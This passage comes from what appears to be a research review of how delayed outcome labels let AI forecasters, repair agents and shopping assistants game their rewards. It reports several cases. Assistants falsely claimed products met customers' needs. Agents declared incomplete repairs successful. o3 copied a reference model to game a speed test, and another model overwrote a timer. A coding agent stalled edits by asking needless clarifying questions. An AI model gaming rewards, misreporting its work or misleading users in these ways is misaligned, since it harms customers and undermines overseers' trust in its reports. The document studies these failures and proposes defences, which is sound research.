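The leak may have had little effect on published results. If it let a forecaster with an average error of 0.20 answer a tenth of the questions perfectly, the forecaster's error would fall only to 0.18. Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that the problems they found inflated earlier claims about AI forecasters. A model that doesn't know the test date can't make the deduction, although one trained on similarly selected questions could learn the pattern without reasoning about dates.

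### Gambling to come first

Paleka and colleagues also describe a way, unrelated to resolution dates, to win a forecasting contest. Many events share a cause. In September 2024, for example, the answers to many questions about US policy in 2025 depended on who would win the presidential election. A forecaster that wanted to top the rankings could pick a winner and answer every question as if that candidate had already won, rather than allow for both results as an honest forecaster would.

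Their worked example uses a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time. Both rates are equally likely, and nobody knows which is true. Three forecasters predict a long series of flips, each giving the same probability of heads on every flip. The table shows each forecaster's average log score. The log score for a flip is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual result, and scores closer to zero are better.

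| Probability of heads | Coin favours heads | Coin favours tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| 33% | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The honest forecaster, who says 50%, has the best average score but almost never wins a long contest, because one of the gamblers will have guessed correctly how the coin would land.

Gambling lowers a forecaster's expected score and helps only if the prize goes to whoever comes first, whereas exploiting resolution dates raises the expected score, so ordinary training can reinforce it. A developer can expose gamblers by testing them over several periods whose outcomes have different shared causes, but this would not expose a forecaster that exploits resolution dates if every period contained the same kind of early answers. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current AI forecasters gamble.

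### When an early yes earns more

Resolution dates can also affect which forecast a forecaster chooses to give. In *Time preference effects in forecasting*, Hoga and Lehmann (2026) consider people who prefer earlier rewards. If an event can happen early, a high forecast may be rewarded quickly, while a low forecast can be proved right only at the deadline.

Suppose an event has probability p of happening by the deadline, including a probability q of happening early. A forecaster values an early reward 1 + r times as much as a later one. Under a standard scoring rule that would otherwise reward honesty, the forecaster does best by reporting

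(p + qr) / (1 + qr)

If p is 50%, q is 20% and the forecaster values early rewards 50% more, the best report is 55%. As r grows, the best report approaches 100%. Training only on answers that arrive early has the same effect as an extremely large r, because later answers are given no weight.

Metaculus awards points soon after a question resolves. Hoga and Lehmann compared events that have a fixed date, such as elections, to events that could happen at any time before a deadline. When 202 active forecasters gave an event a 25% chance, it happened 23.2% of the time if the date was fixed and 17.1% if it could happen early. The difference remained after Hoga and Lehmann adjusted for topic and compared forecasts made by the same person.

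Early-resolution bias can't explain this result, because Hoga and Lehmann included only questions whose deadlines had passed, and the bias would have made the forecasts look too low instead of too high. But people may expect unscheduled events to happen sooner than they do, and the data cannot fully separate that habit from impatience.

Some scoring rules reward high early forecasts even if the forecaster is patient. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, describe a rule that adjusts a score for the share of a question's duration in which the forecaster took part. If a 100-day question resolves after ten days, someone who forecast on all ten gets credit for full participation instead of a tenth. If a forecaster stops after ten days, a high forecast at the start therefore counts fully if it is right and much less if it is wrong.

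### Three systems that learn from later outcomes

AI developers have recently begun to train forecasters on real outcomes. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used questions that software wrote from old news. Han and colleagues' FutureWorld, the daily system described earlier, asks about events that have not happened yet. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent on past events from Polymarket, a website where people bet on the news. The agent forecasts each event on several dates, searching only articles published by each date.

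| | Future-as-Label | FutureWorld | AlphaBet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | January 2026 | April 2026 | October 2026 |
| When the model predicts | As of a past date | At 20:00 each day | As of several past dates for each event |
| When the question resolves | Days to several weeks after that date | Usually the next day | At least two days after the last forecast |
| When the reward comes | During training, from answers already on file | After a check at 20:30 the next day | During training, from answers already on file |
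| Questions without an answer | Discarded if the software is unsure | Discarded after one check | Never included |

Future-as-Label uses the log score as its reward. The other two use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. Always forecasting 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.25.

Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, on 5,120 questions. On 293 separate questions from Metaculus, its Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179. A model seven times its size that did not get this training scored 0.211. Calibration error, the typical gap between the stated probabilities and how often events happened, fell from 0.22 to 0.10.

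Han and colleagues trained three smaller models for eight days on up to 500 questions a day. They tested the version saved after each day on the same 500 new questions. Accuracy generally rose from day to day, and the Brier scores and calibration improved. The trained models also did better on questions with several possible answers, although their training included only yes-or-no questions.

AlphaBet trained GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 events, with about four forecast dates each. Its Brier scores add up the errors on every possible answer, so they range from 0 to 2 and are not comparable with those of Future-as-Label. On 230 later events, training improved the score from 0.731 to 0.626 and accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5%. An otherwise identical agent trained on only one date per event scored 0.668. Using several dates helped most for forecasts made more than two weeks before the event closed.

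### Could early resolution affect these systems?

None of the three papers reports a test for early-resolution bias. In each, the potential size of the bias depends on which questions the developers left out.

FutureWorld's short horizon avoids most of the problem. Many of its questions concern a particular day, such as the highest temperature in Dallas on April 18, so yes and no answers become known at the same time. But some events can happen at any time up to midnight. When the system checks at 20:30, it may find that such an event has already happened, but it can't yet rule out one that hasn't.

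Over five days, the system could not find an answer to 35.65% of its questions at the scheduled check. Late publication, postponements and cancellations explain some of these failures. Han and colleagues acknowledge that discarding the questions wastes useful training data, but they do not report whether the answers would have differed from those of the questions they kept.

More than a third of the answers are missing, so the bias could be large. If 30% of the questions with answers resolved yes, the true share could be anywhere from 19% (if all the missing answers were no) to 55% (if all were yes). Checking the discarded questions again a week later would narrow this range considerably. FutureWorld already waits a day longer in its benchmark than in training, so that more questions have answers.

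Future-as-Label left more time for its questions to resolve. Its training forecasts date from July 2024 to January 2025, and most questions concerned the following days or weeks, so nearly all the deadlines had probably passed well before the paper appeared in January 2026. Software also wrote each question using only earlier news, which avoids another bias that Paleka and colleagues found. Questions written from reports of what happened favour events that happened. A simple model trained on one such dataset could correctly answer more than 80% of its yes-or-no questions without reading any news.

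The greater risk for Future-as-Label comes from how it finds answers. A separate language model searches later news for evidence, and the system discards a question if that model's confidence is too low. News outlets report a minister's resignation but may not report that a minister stayed in office. Suppose 40 of 100 events happen, and the model's confidence is high enough to keep 95% of those questions but only 70% of the others. The training data would then contain 38 yes answers and 42 no answers, making yes about 48% of the total instead of 40%.

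The label would then depend on disclosure, and waiting longer would not necessarily correct it. Turtel and colleagues acknowledge that automating the writing and answering of questions may introduce biases, but they do not report how many questions they discarded or whether confidence depended on the answer.

AlphaBet is the hardest of the three to judge, because its events passed through several filters before training. They come from a dataset described in *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Its training period includes only events whose markets opened on or after June 1, 2025 and closed before March 1, 2026. The effect of this filter depends on what "closed" means, which the paper does not make clear.

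If the resolution date is the day trading stopped, early-resolution bias can enter directly. Suppose a market asks whether a minister will resign by June 30, 2026. If the minister resigns in January, the market closes and the event enters the training data. If not, the market is still open in March, so the event is left out. The agent sees the deadline, so it could learn to answer yes whenever the deadline falls after February 2026. One of the filters slightly reduces this bias by removing markets that lasted less than eight days, including those that closed because the event happened almost at once.

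If "closed" means the scheduled deadline, the bias could run the other way. The dataset's creators searched for news published up to two days before the close and removed events whose outcome was already apparent. This would probably remove events that happened well before their deadlines but keep those that never happened, leaving too few early events in the data.

In a test run for another purpose, Ye and colleagues asked AlphaBet to forecast the 230 later events from the questions alone, without any news. Lower scores are better, and AlphaBet's 0.765 beat the untrained model's 0.801 but was almost the same as the 0.771 from giving every possible answer an equal probability. Any shortcut AlphaBet had learned from the deadlines was therefore of little use on this test as a whole. With the articles it had found, its score improved to 0.628, so most of its skill came from reading the news.

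But only 40 of those events were yes-or-no questions, so a shortcut that worked on them might not show up in the average. A more direct check would be to count the events whose written deadlines fall after the dataset's collection period ended, then compare AlphaBet's scores with and without them.

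## What have experiments on AI agents and assistants found?

AI forecasters cannot change when an event happens, but other AI systems can leave failures that appear only after someone has checked their work. The most relevant evidence comes from studies of agents that repair software and assistants that give shopping advice. The repair agents often stopped before the service had recovered or made repairs that did not last, apparently mostly by mistake. The assistants learned to mislead customers when they were trained on judgements customers made before finding out what they had bought.

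### Two early programs that put off losing

A chess program cannot follow every line of play to the end of the game, so it looks a fixed number of moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, gave the name "horizon effect" to the errors this cut-off causes.

In *Chess as Problem Solving*, Berliner (1974) gives the example of a program that looks three moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately, and whose bishop is about to be trapped. If it first sacrifices a pawn, the opponent must use a move to capture it, so the loss of the bishop falls just beyond the last position the program examines. The program gives up the pawn, but the bishop is in the same danger on the next turn, and the program may then give up a rook. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row, until a winning position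 became hopeless. Looking two moves further caught the simplest threats but not slower ones.

The chess program gained nothing by the delay, because the game would still be decided at the end. It had simply misjudged the position.

In 2013 Tom Murphy wrote a program that played Nintendo games. It used a recording of a person playing to identify numbers in the console's memory that tended to rise, then searched for button presses that would raise them. It played Tetris badly, and just before the next piece would have ended the game, it paused and never resumed. The pause postponed the loss itself, not the report of it. Venture capitalists did much the same when they kept failing companies alive. In Bubble Bobble, the program also paused when it was in trouble, but it resumed once its search had found a good sequence of moves.

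### Testing repairs after the agent has stopped

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents repair software while people are using it. Its 20 tasks involve three applications: an office chat system, a business management system and an online shop. In each task, simulated users keep sending requests to an application with one or more faults, such as a database that rejects new records. The agent has an hour and limited permissions. Each of ten models attempted every task three times at each reasoning-effort setting, for a total of 3,000 attempts.

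Once the agent declares that it has finished, or runs out of time, the test system shuts it down and checks its work. For 180 seconds, the system measures errors, speed and the share of requests that succeed as new requests arrive. It also restarts the affected service or sets off the fault's trigger again, to see whether the repair holds. Finally, it checks that the agent made no forbidden changes and damaged no protected data. The agent cannot see these checks, and an attempt must meet all of them to pass.

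The restart makes a short evaluation window more informative. A setting that is lost whenever a service restarts might cause no trouble for weeks, but the test reveals the problem within minutes.

The agents passed 38% of their attempts, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 59%. According to Fu and colleagues' table of verdicts, another 990 attempts met the standards for live traffic but failed a safety check. A grader that checked only live traffic would have passed 71% of attempts. The safety checks also cover forbidden changes and damaged data, so not all of those 990 were repairs that failed later.

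Fu and colleagues also sorted 1,948 failures by cause, often finding more than one cause for the same failure. In 782 of them, the repair was in place when the agent declared success but did not survive a restart or the next trigger. In 756, the agent declared success while the service was still performing outside its normal limits. These groups overlap, so their counts cannot be added. The paper's main results imply 1,861 failures rather than 1,948. Fu and colleagues do not explain the difference, but it is too small to change the overall pattern.

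### Why did the agents stop too soon?

An agent could not have gained anything in this test by declaring success before its repair failed, because grading began only after the agent stopped. It might still have declared success early out of habit, if earlier training had rewarded doing so. Fu and colleagues' analysis of the agents' actions suggests that ordinary mistakes are a more likely explanation.

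In 1,638 attempts, the agent took every action in the reference solution, yet 672 of these attempts failed. About half of the failures (340) happened only because the service had not recovered. In some of these, a restart was still in progress or a queue of old jobs was still clearing. More often, the fault had already done damage, such as creating duplicate records, that the agent also needed to repair because waiting longer would not have fixed it.

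Nearly all the other failures in this group involved a safety check. Some agents made the right change and then spoiled it. In 38 cases, for example, the agent corrected a limit on database connections and later raised it too far.

The table shows how often attempts passed after the agent had made the full repair.

| What the agent did after the full repair | Attempts | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Made no further changes | 638 | 70% |
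| Made further changes | 931 | 53% |
| Declared success within 2 minutes | 441 | 72% |
| Declared success after 2 to 10 minutes | 782 | 60% |
| Declared success after 10 minutes or more | 143 | 19% |

The quickest declarations failed least often, the opposite of what one would expect if agents were rushing to finish before a bad repair failed. Task difficulty does not fully explain the difference, because on eleven of the twelve tasks with enough data, agents that declared within two minutes did better than those that waited at least five. But this does not mean that waiting causes failure. An agent that notices something wrong will keep working, so many of the slow attempts were probably already going badly.

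Agents also declared success after incomplete repairs. On the tasks with several faults, they made only part of the repair in 595 attempts and declared 549 of these complete, but only 15 of the 595 passed. More reasoning helped little, if at all. Among the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39% at the lowest setting to 44% at the highest, a difference that could be due to chance, while the cost more than doubled.

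A smaller experiment shows how an agent can sincerely report a success that does not last. Fu and colleagues altered one task so that an outside process broke the database again about once a second, and no repair could last. They ran the same agent 17 times on each version of the task, normal and altered. It repaired the fault and correctly said so in every normal run, but in the altered runs it reported success 11 times and failure six times.

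Before each of the 11 false reports, the agent had tested the database by writing to it, and the write had succeeded just before the fault returned. The agent had checked its work too early, as a developer does when labelling a repair before its faults have had time to appear. The later tests caught all 11 false reports.

### Judges that could not agree on reward hacking

Fu and colleagues also asked AI models to look for reward hacking in the records of the agents' actions. Each model gave every attempt a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.85 meant that the agent seemed to have devised a way to pass the checks without doing the intended repair, for example by deliberately settling for a temporary recovery. Scores from 0.3 to below 0.85 covered questionable behaviour that mostly did not affect the result, such as searching for solution files.

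All four judges scored 2,272 of the attempts.

| Judge | Not suspicious | Suspicious | Apparent exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.0% | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.8% | 20.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71.6% | 27.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31.7% | 65.1% | 3.2% |

As judges, GPT-6 Astra found something suspicious in 68% of attempts and Claude Opus 5 in only 15%. This pair had a Cohen's kappa of 0.12, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The judges agreed better about which attempts were more suspicious, so much of the disagreement was about how suspicious an attempt had to be to count. Fu and colleagues did not have enough human verdicts to determine which judge's threshold was right.

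About a quarter of the 3,000 attempts involved repairs that did not last, but even GPT-6 Astra, the strictest judge, classed only about 73 attempts as apparent exploits. Most of the short-lived repairs therefore look like errors, although a record of an agent's actions may not show why it chose them.

The comparison also leaves out attempts without a full set of scores, including 696 that Claude Opus 5.5 refused to judge. If it was more likely to refuse when an agent had attacked the system's security, some of the worst behaviour is missing from the comparison.

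Fu and colleagues did not train any agents on these tasks, so their results cannot show what training would reinforce. A developer who rewarded repairs when agents declared them done would reward some that later failed. That could make short-lived repairs more common, as in the calculation comparing patches with durable fixes, even if agents at first made them only by mistake.

### Assistants trained before the customer knows

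*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on judgements made before the outcome with models trained on later judgements. It appeared in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026.

Many developers train assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers, usually right after reading them, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The value of advice depends on what happens once someone follows it, so people who judge it immediately are partly predicting how it will turn out. The assistant can influence that prediction by making the advice sound better than it is.

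Liang and colleagues tested this with assistants that recommended products, restaurants or online courses. In the shopping version, a customer chooses between three products and has one essential requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television. The assistant can see every product detail, though some are marked as unspecified. The customer has to ask the assistant about the details, then buys a product or leaves with nothing.

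The language model Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customers. For each type of advice, Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons in which a customer visited two shops and chose the one with better service. They trained two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, on these comparisons. In one version, the customer chose without knowing whether the purchased product met the requirement. In the other, called partial hindsight, the customer learned this before choosing.

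In one conversation, a customer asked for the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The assistant trained on immediate judgements recommended a $1,010 model and falsely claimed that it had 8K, although its resolution was unspecified. The assistant trained with hindsight recommended a $1,438 model, the cheapest one known to have 8K.

Liang and colleagues measured how useful the advice was with a score they called true utility. A customer's choice scored −1 if the product lacked the required feature and 0 if the customer bought nothing. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid, so the cheapest one scored 1. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping task, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1. DPO trains a model directly on pairs of answers, while PPO has it produce new answers and rewards those that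 a learned model of the customers' preferences scores highly.

| Training method | When customers judged | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Before learning the outcome | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After learning the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Before learning the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After learning the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

A true utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought a product without the feature they needed, yet they were almost perfectly satisfied. The problem was worse with PPO than with DPO, perhaps because PPO let the assistant try new answers and learn which ones pleased customers. Training Llama-3-8B on immediate judgements also raised satisfaction and lowered true utility for restaurants and courses.

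The effect may extend beyond shopping. On one standard test, Llama-3-8B correctly identified whether an answer was made up in 57% of cases before any shopping training, 50% after training on immediate judgements and 58% after training with hindsight.

### What human customers thought

Liang and colleagues then ran an experiment with 200 people. Half used an assistant trained on immediate judgements, and half used one trained with hindsight. Each person received a shopping requirement, questioned the assistant and decided whether to buy. They rated the service, and those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement. Everyone then rated the service again, and buyers could return the product. Liang and colleagues used these returns to measure regret.

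| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer using only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the more honest assistant. The differences in later ratings, true utility and regret were far too large to be due to chance. However, participants shopped to meet requirements the researchers had given them and did not spend their own money. People might question an assistant more carefully before a real purchase.

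This experiment is direct evidence that training on early labels can favour actions whose harm surfaces late. The assistants made claims that customers could check only after giving their ratings, but they did not delay any reports. The experiment also does not show that the assistants kept track of when customers gave their ratings. The customers had to rely on the assistants for information, and a better-informed judge might have rejected the false claims immediately.

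### When can simulated hindsight replace waiting?

Liang and colleagues had a language model predict the outcome after a simulated customer chose a product, instead of waiting for the results of real purchases. The assistant could persuade the customer to buy the wrong television, but falsely claiming that it had 8K resolution would not change the predicted outcome, because the prediction did not depend on the sales conversation.

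This separation can help even if the simulator is sometimes wrong. When Liang and colleagues used the assistant's own model to simulate the outcomes, true utility under PPO was 0.12, lower than with the larger simulator but far higher than −0.71. An inaccurate simulator makes some labels wrong, but the assistant cannot add to those errors by exaggerating to customers.

Liang and colleagues also proved a result about how much hindsight a judge needs. Suppose each period's consequences count for γ times as much as the previous period's, with γ less than 1, and the reward in any period lies between r₁ and r₂. If a judge sees N periods into the future, the difference in value between two answers that the judge observes is within

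γᴺ⁺¹ × (r₂ − r₁) / (1 − γ)

of the true difference over all time. The error shrinks towards zero as N grows, so a judge who tends to prefer better outcomes will make nearly the same choices as one who could see everything.

The guarantee depends heavily on γ. The error is at most γᴺ⁺¹ times the largest possible total difference. If each day counts for 10% less than the day before, 30 days of hindsight leave an error of at most 3.8% of that difference. If each day counts for only 1% less, the limit is 73%. The guarantee is therefore reassuring mainly when later consequences matter little. If a software fault would be just as harmful in three months as today, a month of hindsight could miss most of the harm.

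The proof concerns outcomes that the judge actually observes, so it does not establish how accurate a simulation must be. The simulator could easily be accurate in the shopping task because it only had to determine whether a product had a certain feature. In the billing repair, it would have to predict that the program would later receive an invoice the agent had overlooked. A simulator that could do this reliably could probably have warned the agent beforehand. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages.

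Hindsight can also miss false claims if it leaves out information about the products a customer didn't buy. In one case, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant trained with partial hindsight recommended a $950 model and falsely claimed that no other option met the requirement, although it could see a suitable one for $770. Waiting longer would not have exposed the false claim, because the customer would learn only that the $950 dishwasher had adjustable racks. Liang and colleagues also tested a version that showed customers the details of every product, which would expose such claims, but outside a simulation that information may not be available to anyone.

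The simulated customers seem to have been realistic, though the check was limited. In ten shopping scenarios, each judged by 30 people, the simulated customer preferred the same shop as the human majority every time and took the same action as people did 95% of the time. Current assistants are far more capable than Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, so they might give better advice, or they might be better at persuading customers to accept bad advice.

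### False measurements that need no delay

Some well-known cases of gaming involve time but not a reporting lag. In 2025 METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, reported that a model had overwritten the timer that measured how fast its program ran. The timer's reading was false from the start, and waiting longer to score the program would not have corrected it. A developer can prevent this by keeping the timer where the agent cannot change it, but that would not help with a repair that fails after the score is final.

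A fast result can mislead even when the timer is accurate. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 model had to speed up a program that trains another model, while leaving the trained model almost unchanged. An obvious shortcut is to skip the training and copy the finished model supplied for comparison. An AI judge found that o3 cheated in all ten runs. Forbidding it to copy the model made no difference, but warning it that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced cheating to three in ten runs.

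In some of its messages, o3 referred openly to the scoring, and in one it wrote "Real training is unnecessary for scoring". Such a message is stronger evidence of gaming than a repair that happens to fail after a restart, because it connects the shortcut to how the developer calculated the score. Fu and colleagues also found clear tampering in an early version of their tasks, when Claude Opus 5 ran its own code on the part of the system that did the grading. They had left out some of the requirements for submitting work, a flaw they later fixed.

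A lower score on a later test does not prove gaming, even when there is no delay. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests for individual features and hidden tests that combined the same features. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues treat the whole difference as reward hacking. Some of it clearly was, as when one agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had merely memorised the test inputs.

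However, weaker models had larger gaps, which could mean they were less able to make the features work together. A repair that passes an early check but fails a late one has the same two possible explanations.

### The experiment that would test for exploiting a lag

None of these experiments trained an agent on delayed reports and varied the delay, so none shows an agent learning to exploit it. Liang and colleagues varied what customers knew when they judged an assistant. Fu and colleagues delayed the grading but did not use the grades for training.

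To run such an experiment, researchers could extend Incident-Arena with tasks that let the agent choose between a durable repair and an easier one that fails after ten minutes. They could train one group of agents on results reported after three minutes and another on results reported after 20. If the first group came to prefer the easier repair and the second did not, the timing of the reports would have caused the difference.

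The researchers could also state a different reporting time in each task and check whether the agents chose the easier repair only when that time was under ten minutes. This would help them tell whether the agents were responding to the timing or following a fixed habit.

A separate set of tasks could let the agent delay a failure report without changing the repair. If the agent held back more reports when the delay would push them past the cut-off, that would be evidence that it was exploiting the reporting lag itself, since the repair would fail at the same time either way. The researchers would also need a control group in which delaying a report didn't affect the reward, because some agents may be slow to report failures for reasons unrelated to the score.

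## Which ways of timing labels reduce the gaming, and what do they cost?

No one appears to have published an experiment that trained AI agents under several rules for timing labels and compared how much they gamed each one. The evidence comes from calculations, studies of people and small experiments on related problems. Each rule prevents some kinds of gaming but not others, so a developer would probably have to combine several.

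| Design | Move it blocks | Move it leaves open | Main evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score every action at the same age | Patching just before a cut-off date | Choosing repairs that fail after the window | Calculation | Slower learning |
| Count silence as failure | Hiding or stalling bad news | Hurrying or faking good news | Bandit theory | Penalises good work that nobody confirms |
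| Shorter lags and independent timestamps | Stalling and backdating | Choosing repairs that fail slowly | US stock option grants | Monitoring equipment and loss of privacy |
| Look-back window | Handing over just before a failure | Handing over earlier | Crash-reporting rules, with no measured effect | Blames some agents wrongly |
| Checks at random later dates | Choosing repairs that outlast a fixed date | Hiding faults that the check can't find | Trial with fish vendors in Chile | Staff time and long waits |
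| Reward that the developer can withdraw | Choosing repairs that fail slowly | Stalling and hiding, unless the penalty is large | Calculation and the theory of pay | Training has already used the reward |
| Approval before the outcome (MONA) | Plans to influence later reports | Misleading the overseer immediately | Three small experiments | Loses good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand |

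### Scoring every repair at the same age

Tracking every repair for the same length of time removes the gain from patching just before a fixed cut-off date, but the agent can still choose repairs that fail after the tracking ends.

The rule works only if the developer holds back early failure labels until the window closes. Suppose the window is 90 days but the developer trains on each failure as soon as someone reports it. After a week, 1,000 durable fixes would have produced 97 failure labels and 1,000 patches only 66, so training would favour the patches. Holding back every label until the window closes avoids this, but the developer then learns nothing from a repair for three months.

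### What silence should be worth

An agent has an incentive to hide a failure whenever no report scores higher than a reported failure, and to hurry or invent a success whenever a confirmed success scores higher than no report. Because training needs successes to score higher than failures, no score for a missing report can remove both incentives. The developer has to decide which kind of interference is easier to prevent by other means.

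Counting missing evidence as failure works best when the agent can't influence the evidence of success. In Incident-Arena, Fu and colleagues test repairs after the agent has stopped and fail any attempt with missing or malformed evidence. An agent therefore can't gain by disabling a measurement, and good repairs rarely lack evidence because the test system collects the measurements itself.

Customers report less reliably. If 90% of durable fixes work but only 30% of satisfied customers confirm that they do, the agent is rewarded for only 27% of those fixes. An agent that could choose its jobs would then get more reward by picking customers who are likely to confirm than by making better repairs. Bandit methods such as pessimistic elimination reduce the harm by treating the low value as only the bottom of a range, but the range stays wide while results go unreported.

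### Reports the agent cannot delay or redirect

In the billing example, the customer took 11 of the 32 days to report the failure. Software that sends failures straight to the developer could remove those 11 days and the agent's opportunity to stall. The best evidence that shorter lags help is that backdating of stock options fell after the two-day filing rule, although the scandals of 2002 probably contributed to the fall.

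Faster reporting does not shorten the 21 days before the repair failed. A developer can sometimes shorten that period by provoking the failure, as Incident-Arena does when it restarts a service. For the billing program, the developer could run a year of old invoices through the repaired code on day 0. This would expose the overlooked type if it had appeared in that year. But it would also teach the agent to handle old invoices, whether or not the repair worked on new ones.

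A look-back window counts failures against an agent if they happen soon after it hands off its work. Under NHTSA's 30-second rule, a driving system can't keep a crash out of the record by giving up control just before impact. Similarly, a developer could count a software failure against every agent that worked on the code in the previous 30 days.

The look-back has to cover the time over which the agent can see a failure coming. That may be seconds for an agent driving a car but months for one making a repair. If an agent makes a patch and hands over the ticket the same day, a 30-day look-back catches 39% of the patch's eventual failures and a 90-day one catches 78%. With the longer look-back, more agents also take the blame for other agents' mistakes, which gives them a reason to avoid code that someone else has recently changed.

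### Reviewing a random share of jobs

Following up every repair for months can take a lot of work, because someone has to determine whether a later fault came from that repair. A developer could instead give the reward after seven days, review a random share r of the jobs at day 90, and withdraw the reward for any reviewed job with a failure reported since day 7.

If a repair fails with probability p and the mean delay is m days, the average amount withdrawn per job is

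r × p × (exp(−7/m) − exp(−90/m))

The difference in brackets is the share of failures reported between day 7 and day 90. For the durable fix, the average is r × 0.10 × 0.030, or 0.003r. For the patch, it is r × 0.60 × (0.890 − 0.223), or 0.400r. The patch scores 0.031 more than the durable fix at day 7, so the two are equal when

r = 0.031 / (0.400 − 0.003) = 0.078

Reviewing about 8% of jobs therefore makes the durable fix the better choice. If the agent can double the patch's mean delay to 120 days, the patch's early lead grows to 0.063, and the average withdrawal falls to 0.283r because fewer failures arrive by day 90. The developer must then review 0.063 / (0.283 − 0.003), or about 23% of jobs.

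| Share reviewed | Durable fix | Patch | Patch with doubled delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.903 | 0.934 | 0.966 |
| 8% | 0.903 | 0.902 | 0.943 |
| 23% | 0.902 | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| All | 0.900 | 0.534 | 0.683 |

These are break-even rates. At 8% the durable fix leads by less than 0.001, too little to change the agent's behaviour quickly. At 20% it leads the ordinary patch by about 0.05.

Reviews at these rates work against the patch because the patch fails so often, but they don't stop an agent from stalling complaints about the repairs it makes. The agent loses its reward if a complaint arrives on day 5. If it delays the complaint until day 10, it keeps the reward unless the developer reviews that job, so with 8% of jobs reviewed it keeps 92% of the reward on average. If a review leads the developer to withdraw the reward, the agent is no worse off than if it had never stalled.

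To remove the gain from stalling, the developer has to deduct at least 1/r rewards for each failure it finds, or 12.5 rewards when it reviews 8% of jobs. At exactly 1/r, the average score is the same as if the developer had applied a 90-day window to every job. The deduction is again an inverse-probability weight, but here the developer sets the probability of review, so it doesn't have to estimate that probability or assume that the missing results resemble the others.

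Rare, large deductions make the scores noisy. If the developer reviews 1% of jobs and deducts 100 rewards for each failure, the average score for patches is still 0.534, but the variance is about 160 times as large as with a full 90-day window, so the developer would need about 160 times as many patches to measure the average as precisely.

If the reviewer only reads complaints, even a large deduction doesn't deter an agent from preventing complaints altogether. To detect this, the reviewer would have to test the repair or contact the customer.

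### Why the review date should vary

A review on day 90 encourages repairs that last only until day 91. Varying the date helps more than keeping it secret, because training strengthens whatever scored well, and an agent can learn habits that suit a fixed date without knowing the date. If the developer picks each review date at random from day 8 to day 360, about three quarters of reviews would catch a repair that failed on day 91. But the average review would come about six months after the repair, so the agent would learn more slowly.

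In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) tested the timing of audits in a randomised trial with Chilean vendors who sold fish illegally. They tracked the vendors by sending people who posed as customers. Audits on a predictable schedule worked less well because the vendors learned to get round them. Frequent audits also worked less well, apparently because they gave vendors more chances to learn. In their 2019 draft, they report that some vendors hid their sales from inspectors.

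That finding is a reason not to just increase the review rate, since each review gives a repair agent another chance to learn what reviewers overlook. The developer may need to vary how it tests repairs as well as when.

### Withdrawing a reward after training on it

Withdrawing a reward from an AI agent is harder than asking an employee to return money, because the training step has already changed the agent. The developer can run a second step with the opposite sign, but the agent will have changed in other ways by then, so the second step won't exactly undo the first. Retraining from an older version would be cleaner but could waste months of work.

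The agent can also learn a lot before the first review. In the earlier policy-gradient example, the agent chose the patch 90% of the time after about 43,000 repairs. An agent that makes 500 repairs a day would reach that point in 86 days, before the developer had withdrawn any rewards. The developer could avoid this by training more slowly at first or by reviewing a backlog of old repairs before training began.

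Large penalties also encourage an agent to avoid any job that might fail. Cursor reports that its coding agent, Composer, learned to put off risky edits by asking users clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Without a fix, the agent would have made far fewer edits, but Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

### The theory of deferred pay

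Economists have studied how long an employer should wait before paying for work whose quality becomes clear slowly. *Only Time Will Tell* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2019) models a worker who makes one hidden choice, about which signals arrive over time. The employer wants the worker to make the choice that takes more effort, and can promise a bonus that depends on the signals received by the time it is paid.

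Suppose a human contractor chooses between the durable fix and the patch, and the durable fix takes $100 more work. The employer offers a bonus if nobody has reported a failure by day t. Let D(t) and P(t) be the chances that the durable fix and the patch reach day t without a report. The bonus has to make the durable fix worth at least $100 more to the contractor than the patch, so it must be at least 100 / (D(t) − P(t)). A contractor who makes the durable fix collects it with probability D(t), so its average value is

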